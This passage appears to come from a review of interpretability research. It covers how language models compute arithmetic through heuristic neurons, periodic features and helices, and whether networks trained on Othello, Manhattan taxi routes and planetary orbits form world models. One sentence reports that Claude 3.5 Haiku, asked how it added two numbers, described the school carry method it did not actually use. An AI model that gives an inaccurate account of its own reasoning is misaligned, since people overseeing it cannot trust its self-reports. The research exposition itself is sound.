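3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and that of 38, the answer to the other problem, rises.

If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the probability after it, the effect of the component is

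½ · [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

Only a few attention heads had much effect. Each copies information about one of the numbers or the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues then kept this circuit and replaced everything else with its average activity over all arithmetic problems. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

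faithfulness = (N_circuit − N_nothing) / (N_model − N_nothing)

N is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. The subscripts refer to the circuit alone, a model with every component averaged, and the intact model. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations.

The answer could be read from the last position only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers examined individual MLP neurons in those 16 layers. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. This alone is not evidence against a general procedure, since the school methods for adding and multiplying also differ.

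Nikankin and colleagues compared the pairs of numbers that activate each neuron with the answers whose scores the neuron raises. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers. The researchers call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic depends on one of the two numbers, for example on whether it is even, and often supplies information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. Other types of heuristic respond to remainders, digit patterns, or two equal numbers.

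A neuron counted as implementing a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 0.6 with the problems the heuristic should cover. By this test, 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation fitted at least one type of heuristic. The researchers drew up the list of types after looking at activity patterns, and a neuron may fit several. Most of these neurons therefore have a pattern that people can describe, but a description with an overlap of 0.6 can miss much of what a neuron does.

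### Removing the heuristics

If the heuristics produce the answers, disabling one should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one heuristic type at a time, then tested the model on 100 problems that matched the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which the intact model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on the matching problems and by less on the others. It did not fall further because several other heuristics still supported each answer, and because many neurons do not respond to some of the problems their heuristic should cover.

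In a second test, the researchers used each problem's two numbers and answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. This hurt the model's performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. One can therefore predict from the problem alone which neurons the model needs. This is the best evidence that the heuristic labels describe what the neurons do.

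The model's mistakes fit the account less neatly, because a bag of rules would be expected to fail where it has gaps. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct with 50 incorrect answers, the problems with wrong answers had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's score was slightly lower. Within the range of numbers tested, the failures look more like a noisy calculation than like missing rules.

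To see whether heuristics replace some earlier method, the researchers examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, the earliest available checkpoint with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At earlier checkpoints, neurons that kept their role to the end of training already accounted for an average of 79 percent of the total contribution from heuristic neurons. At every checkpoint, accuracy fell close to zero when the researchers switched off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched the problem. They therefore found no sign of a separate method that later faded, though one could have existed before step 23,000.

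### Waves, a helix and two parallel paths

Other researchers have found a more orderly structure in the same task. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.7 percent of new problems correctly. They worked out which answers each layer favours. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some components raise the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raise the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8.

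These preferences are waves over the number line. A wave with period T that peaks at 108 gives candidate c the score

cos(2π(c − 108)/T)

With T = 10, the numbers 98, 108 and 118 all score 1, so this wave identifies the last digit but not the number's size. With T = 520, the score is 1 for 108, 0.35 for 208 and 0.9999 for 107. The long wave rules out distant numbers but barely distinguishes neighbours. It need not peak at exactly the right number, because the short waves determine which nearby number scores highest. The prominent short periods were 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

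Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering long or short waves out of the output of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table gives the accuracy after filtering.

| Filtered component | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors matched the explanation. Removing the long waves from the MLPs produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit, while removing the short waves from the attention layers produced answers that were off by less than 6.

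The waves came from the model's earlier training on text. The same architecture trained on addition from random weights had none and reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from random weights reached 54 percent accuracy, but it reached 100 percent in all five runs when its number vectors were copied from the pre-trained model and held fixed. The number vectors of models from other developers also have periods of 2, 5 and 10. Their training data could easily explain this agreement, because people write numbers in base ten.

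Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a geometric description in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sums of two numbers below 100 and described the vector for a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that moves around a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, so the combination is called a generalised helix. Patching the full vector for the first number, a, into a run with a different first number raised the score of the correct answer in GPT-J by up to 8.34. Patching in only the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions of greatest variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result does not come from an overly flexible formula. The helix did worse than the nine directions on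 three other tasks, including division by 5, so the models' number vectors probably contain further structure.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method proposed for modular addition. Their evidence does not distinguish it from the Pizza, because the two methods differ in how they combine two angles, and the researchers could not isolate that step. Either method would end with a helix for a + b. The researchers also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, since the a + b helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

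A third description comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replaced its MLPs with an imitation built from 30 million more readable features, and traced which features influenced the answer to 36 + 59. They found two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
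- The other path handles the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model can find the sum without carrying a 1, as long as its estimate is within about 5 of the true sum. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carry.

The last-digit feature resembles an entry in a memorised table, but it is active outside written sums too. Lindsey and colleagues found it in tables of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also helps the model complete citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.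 A rule that covers a narrow piece of arithmetic can therefore apply in many contexts. The tracing method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the clear account of this sum may not be typical.

### One neuron and the group it belongs to

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into studies that find algorithms, such as Kantamneni and Tegmark's, and studies that find heuristics, such as Zhou and colleagues'. Yet these two studies describe numbers using nearly the same periods, which suggests that the dispute is partly about what to call the mechanism.

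Kantamneni and Tegmark's own analysis of neurons makes the connection explicit. They approximated the input to each important neuron in GPT-J by a sum of straight-line terms and waves:

N(a, b) = Σ c_t · t + Σ c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)

The variable t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, T is one of the four periods, and the constants c and d differ between neurons. If the largest term has T = 2 and t = a, the neuron responds to whether the first number is even. With T = 10 and t = a + b, it responds most to sums with certain last digits. With T = 100, it responds most to a band of sums, much like a range heuristic. About 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80 percent of the problems, and the fitted formulas achieved roughly three quarters of the performance that those neurons' real activity did. Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same model, and their categories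 are close to what one would see by examining such neurons individually.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the neurons work in groups. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does not move six places around a circle, although it represents the months on one.

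They established this by moving activity between prompts. When they transferred activity from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. More than 60 percent of such transfers gave the expected sum, if answers exactly 100 too large are included, and none gave a month. For "twenty months after October", which the model answers wrongly, the transfer often produced the correct intermediate sum of 30. The circle of months also does not appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. The model has a circular representation but does not use it for this calculation, so inferring the algorithm from the geometry would have led to the wrong conclusion.

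Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum modulo one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Suppose that three neurons in the cluster for period 10 are most active for sums ending in 3, 6 and 9 respectively. Each neuron alone looks like a rough rule about last digits, but their activations together give a position on a circle with ten places, and hence the exact last digit. The neurons of a Pizza network similarly compute an angle together that no single neuron represents.

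*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reaches a similar view by studying circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B. It suggests that heuristic neurons may be "single-neuron approximations" of routines that each handle one digit position. This suggestion is based on a small set of neurons examined by eye, so Feucht and colleagues' result is stronger evidence.

The accounts are mostly compatible as descriptions of neurons, but they conflict over whether the rules are independent. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of unrelated heuristics, and argue that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. For the addition in layer 18, "unrelated" seems wrong, because the neurons divide the computation in a regular way. The word may still be right for other parts of the circuit. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, while the heuristics account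 also covers multiplication and division, where the helix explains less. The account from Feucht and colleagues also involves only 28 neurons in one layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 200 in each of 16 layers. Many of the other neurons may convert a finished sum into an answer token, as the later MLPs do in GPT-J.

Models that represent numbers with the same periods can still use different algorithms. In the GPT-2-XL model that Zhou and colleagues studied, the attention layers contribute most to computing the last digit, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs compute the sum. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models with similar periodic representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how these representations function. In models trained on addition from scratch, the way the text is split into tokens determines whether the periods appear. If each number is a single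 token, several strategies work, and which representation emerges depends partly on chance and on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. These results are closer to weak universality at best, because the models share the number system that people use but differ in the mechanisms built on it.

### Different circuits for variants of one task

Researchers usually search for a circuit using examples of one task, and the search returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether this procedure can hide several mechanisms. The study first mixed additions with an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found on the box task alone had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found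 on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as well as or better than the circuits found separately. High faithfulness, such as the arithmetic circuit's 0.96, therefore does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

The study's 136 comparisons covered 32 variants of four tasks in three models. The variants differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. The table shows how often the circuit from one variant in a comparison explained the other.

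| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person in a sentence | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, because a circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. In one example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also explained sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not explain sums of three. The evidence for separate mechanisms in addition is weak, because there are only five pairs, all in one model, and none failed in both directions.

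*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models used largely the same neurons for a calculation whether it was presented as an equation, Python code or a word problem. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form. The shared neurons also belonged to the same kinds of heuristic in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed run corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

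Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The repair is partly expected, because the copied activity comes from a run in which those neurons were already producing the right answer, but it shows that the later stages can use that activity in either form. Together with the reuse of 28 neurons for months and hours, this suggests that the arithmetic neurons are shared across many kinds of question.

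Whether a circuit looks stable also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, in five models. They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit made up of parts that occur in the circuits of at least half of all examples. They measured specificity as how much more a task's performance drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. The ranges below cover two methods for finding circuits.

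| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Extra damage to the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 78–89% | 0.7–5.4 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 4–5% | 27–29 percentage points |

Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but change from example to example. Circuits made of larger components are more consistent across examples, but they are nearly the same for unrelated tasks. Addition was a partial exception, because removing the large components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

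A bag of heuristics would explain the low consistency of neurons, because a rule for answers between 150 and 180 applies to few problems. Periodic groups would also explain it, because a neuron that responds most to sums ending in 3 or 4 is inactive for most sums. The result therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations. It also depends on the method, since the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 16 percent of their neurons.

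### Answers in one step and the heuristics hypothesis

All these experiments test answers that particular models, most of them small, give in one step. They don't establish limits on current systems, which reason at length before answering and can prove new theorems. Even the single-step results depend on how numbers are split into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that the school method requires separate digits, so a model that receives each digit as its own token might work differently. Carrying also becomes relevant again when the numbers are long. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account by Wen and colleagues in which most errors in sums of long numbers, such as ten-digit ones, are off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

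*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* makes much broader claims than the arithmetic studies. It treats heuristics as a model of everything that networks compute and also proposes, with less confidence, that a system can reach human-level general intelligence and beyond just by learning many heuristics and how to combine them. It proposes heuristics instead of features as the basic object of study, because they describe what a component does for the task at hand. Its rough guess is that explaining one pass through a model might take between a thousand and a million heuristics. This would not require a list of every heuristic in the model, so the essay suggests looking for less demanding methods that explain only a single pass.

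One commenter replied that a system can be hard to understand even if its parts are simple, as with a computer built from logic gates. The commenter suggested limits that would give the hypothesis content, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones. The essay's author preferred to wait for more experiments, and expected that a list of heuristics would at least be easier to understand than the original model. That is plausible for 226 − 68, where a handful of rules narrows down the answer, but less clear for a calculation that uses a million rules.

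Another commenter objected that models which write out their reasoning also search and follow algorithms, and pointed to an experiment with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in online text, while a shift of 1 takes the fewest steps to undo. Memorised patterns should therefore help most with a shift of 13, and a step-by-step procedure that sometimes makes mistakes should do best with a shift of 1. GPT-4 did well on both, which suggests that it combines memorised patterns with a step-by-step procedure. A third participant cited a proof that even very simple linear predictors can in principle carry out any algorithm if they write down enough intermediate steps. A model could therefore use narrow rules within each step and still follow a general procedure across many steps.

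The essay's author answered that the cipher result could itself come from heuristics, if the model has rules that shift a letter by one place and a limited ability to chain them. This explanation can be tested. If it is right, researchers should find separate components that turn b into a and c into b, and others that combine them. Disabling one of these rules should worsen the model's performance on the letters it covers but not on the others.

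## World models and heuristics in games, maps and physics

To predict a legal move in a board game or the next turn of a taxi ride, a network needs the current position of the pieces or the taxi. Unlike the numbers in an addition problem, this position may not be in the input, and the network then has to work it out from a list of earlier moves. It might build an internal copy of the board or the city, called a world model, and use that to choose a move. It might instead get from the list to an answer by narrow rules like those in arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a network has a world model.

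### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experiments can test. They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, a camera supplies the network's input, and the output drives the motors. Suppose that a middle layer encodes the robot's position on a floor plan. This position is a world model if, for every state w of the room,

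g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here α(w) is the camera image, f₁ is the part of the network up to the middle layer, g reads a position from that layer's activity, and φ(w) is the robot's true position on the plan. Both g and φ must be simple. Usually g is linear, because a complicated g could compute the position itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Three more conditions exclude trivial cases:

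- The world model is learned if no equally simple function could read it from the input. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of which city is the capital of which country, so finding one in a language model doesn't show that its layers computed it.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to report the robot's position has to represent that position anyway.
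- It is causal if changing the encoded position changes the output in the way the floor plan predicts.

The definition covers only the current state of the world, not the ability to simulate the effects of an action. It also doesn't depend on accuracy. A program that looks up every game of tic-tac-toe in a table makes no mistakes but has no model of the game. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, so a network can have a world model and still rely partly on heuristics.

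### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The colour of a disc can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and it learned to predict the next one without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error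 rate of 0.02 percent.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than probes on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about as few as 1.7 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs by color. Linear probes that instead classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move were right 99.6 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" one move later, so no single direction in the network's activity can represent black throughout a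 game.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activity. The board therefore meets the causal condition. It also appears to be learned, since linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right only about 35 percent of the time on an untrained network.

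The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Simpler rules may be enough at that stage, because fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the board representation still changed the network's choices late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

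### The rules that compute the board

In 2024, another group of researchers examined how Othello-GPT computes the board, and found many rules that each apply to a small part of it. One of them concerns four neighbouring squares in a line:

If a disc is played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The rule is a good guess, because the new disc has often just trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It is wrong if the new disc trapped discs in another direction and B4 or C4 still belongs to the player to move. In such cases, the network gets the board right only in later layers, where other rules outweigh the mistake. The estimate for a single square often rises and falls several times across layers.

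The model seems to get from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own, and there are 1,036 such patterns on the board. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons usually had a small effect. In the layers before the last, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and barely changed the others. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

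The researchers' best guess was that the network is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm as well. The architecture makes this hard to settle. With only eight layers, the network can't replay up to 60 moves one after another. It also can't start from the previous move's finished board, because that board is complete only in a late layer, which the early layers at the next position can't read. The network therefore has to work out many squares at once, and any fast parallel calculation, even a standard circuit for adding two numbers, looks like a mass of local checks when its parts are examined individually. A more informative test would be whether a short description generates all the heuristics, such as one pattern repeated for every square and direction. If it does, the heuristics are a parallel version of an algorithm, much as groups of neurons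 in Llama 3.1 8B together compute the last digit of a sum.

Othello-GPT shows that a network can compute a clean variable, the state of the board, using hundreds of messy local rules. Researchers can predict how editing the network's representation of the board will change its moves without knowing any of these rules. Finding the rules also does not show that the network lacks a world model.

Othello-GPT only had to predict legal moves, which did not require planning, whereas the chess network Leela Chess Zero has to find good moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela internally represents the best future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. This is evidence that training can produce a form of look-ahead as well as rules about the current position.

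### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judge a network by its behaviour instead of its internals. By their definition, a network has recovered the world if it can generate every possible sequence of moves and no impossible ones. Checking only whether each next move is legal is a weak test. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 squares, where play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions because few columns are full.

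Their main example is the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal turn almost every time, and the first found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

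Vafa and colleagues then tested the networks on pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Both routes can be continued in the same ways, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations for both. The random-walk network passed this test only half the time, and the other two no more than 10 percent of the time. The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's rides, adding a street wherever a ride took a turn that doesn't exist. Even the random-walk network's map had many streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over others. When the researchers added random errors to correct rides at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

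Othello-GPT did better on the same tests when trained on random games. It passed 98 percent of the comparisons between games that lead to the same board, while a version trained on championship games passed almost none. Random games cover many more situations than expert games, which probably explains much of the difference. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them consistently in only 21 percent of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

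Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they calculated the network's average activity when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors identified the taxi's location with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. The researchers then "teleported" the taxi by replacing the vector for its current intersection with the vector for another one next to the destination. For 94 percent of intersections, the network took the correct turn from the new location in more than half of the trials. They also found a circular feature, or "compass", that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching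 distant destinations.

A network with an accurate map can still take illegal turns because its representations of intersections interfere with one another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that overlap, since 244 dimensions contain 90 percent of the variation among them. The signal for the true intersection is usually strong enough to dominate. But the test rides were much longer than those in training, with start and destination typically 32 moves apart instead of 9. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal weakens and that of another intersection can take over. The network may then take a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so many mix-ups are harmless, and only 8.5 percent of the test rides included an illegal turn.

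Beckmann and colleagues also repeated the comparison of routes to the same intersection. The network had the correct location at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. When they continuously strengthened the signal for the true location, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the route comparison score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, although 0.69 is well short of 1.

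Their defence does not cover the other two networks, as the table shows. The first two rows come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last two come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Test | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same continuations after two routes to one place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid rides when random detours replace 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
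| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection recovered by a linear probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The two networks trained on direct routes do well on ordinary trips but have a poor internal map and fail as soon as they have to leave their route. Both have a working internal representation of direction, so they seem to combine it with information about common routes.

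Whether the random-walk network has a world model depends on the definition. Under the behavioural definition, it has not recovered Manhattan's street map, because it sometimes accepts impossible routes. It does have a causal world model by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, though that model becomes less reliable outside the training distribution. The behavioural definition matters more to passengers, but someone trying to repair the network needs the causal one, because a missing map and a weak location signal require different repairs.

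### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A network can also predict well with the wrong kind of model. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

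They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, because a network with a Newtonian model should need little data to learn this. Given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. They found five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law when a model received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for different tasks.

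Part of this test may be too hard for any network. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its acceleration barely depends on its mass, so a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same orbit. The planet's positions therefore contain very little information about its mass. This lack of information does not explain why the formulas also got the distance wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, agree that the network had no Newtonian model, but attribute this to choices in its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors explained only 86 percent of its variation.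 A network that locates planets so imprecisely can hardly calculate the distances that the law requires. In small experiments with V intervals and D training tokens, the unexplained share of the variation was about

0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. The type of model then depended on how many past positions the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

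r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun, and M is the sun's mass. The next position depends only on the last two and the pull of gravity. Networks limited to the recent past developed representations of this force. Networks with a long history fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done.

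Both models describe the same orbits correctly, so accurate prediction does not determine which one a network learns. This fits Kulveit's view that shared abstractions depend on the learner's constraints as well as on the world. The experiment provides limited evidence about whether networks can discover physical laws, because Liu and colleagues chose the short history knowing that the law needs only the recent past.

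Vafa and colleagues found another kind of partial model in Othello. They fine-tuned a sequence model to output the board, and its incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the true ones. They concluded that the model recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network similarly groups states by their legal moves but also has a detailed map, so such grouping doesn't prove that a network lacks a fuller world model.

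### A proof that an encoder recovers the world's variables

Most of these networks learned to predict the next move or position in a sequence. LeJEPA instead trains an encoder to give similar vectors to related views, such as neighbouring frames of a video. An encoder could do this by giving every input the same vector, so LeJEPA also requires the vectors to follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that the best possible encoder under this method recovers the latent variables behind its data.

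Let z be the n latent variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints. An unknown process turns them into an image, from which the encoder computes n outputs, h(z). The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The latent variables are independent of one another and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The second view comes from z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1.
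- The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are latent variables, and the outputs are exactly Gaussian.
- Training finds the best solution, with unlimited data.

The average squared distance between the vectors of two related views is then at least 2(1 − ρ)n. The encoder reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof rests on the fact that nonlinear functions of z are harder to predict from one view to the next. Since each output has variance 1, minimising the distance is the same as maximising the correlation between the two views. One can split an output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which account for shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of its variance. The correlation is

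w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one only 0.81. The best outputs are therefore linear, and a linear map whose outputs are independent with variance 1 must be a rotation or reflection. The result holds approximately when the loss is near its minimum. If the outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the loss is δ above its minimum, the average squared error is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

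Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent latent variables, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. In simulations that met the assumptions, the encoder recovered more than 99.9 percent of the variation in up to 1,024 latent variables. From images of a robot arm with two joints, it recovered 95 percent when the researchers drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, but at most half when the arm moved under a control policy. Goal-directed movement covers the possible positions unevenly, as the shortest taxi routes do in Manhattan.

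This result, unlike the theorem on natural latents, concerns what a particular training objective rewards, so it is closer to the selection theorem that the natural abstraction hypothesis lacks. Two encoders that reach the optimum in the same world differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they have the same geometry. But a rotation can mix the variables, so this theorem, like the one on natural latents, does not single out a gear's speed and temperature over blends of the two.

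The theorem also does not determine how the encoder computes its outputs. A network could compute Qz with a compact procedure or with thousands of local rules that correct one another, which is how Othello-GPT computes the state of its board.

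## Whether training favours general machinery or special-case rules

Several researchers argue that training favours general machinery over local rules like those in Othello-GPT, and that this makes separate networks become similar. Their arguments depend on premises about the number of tasks, the size of the network and the kind of solution that training favours. Critics have disputed each of these premises, and experiments on small networks have tested some of them.

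### Many tasks, large networks and simple functions

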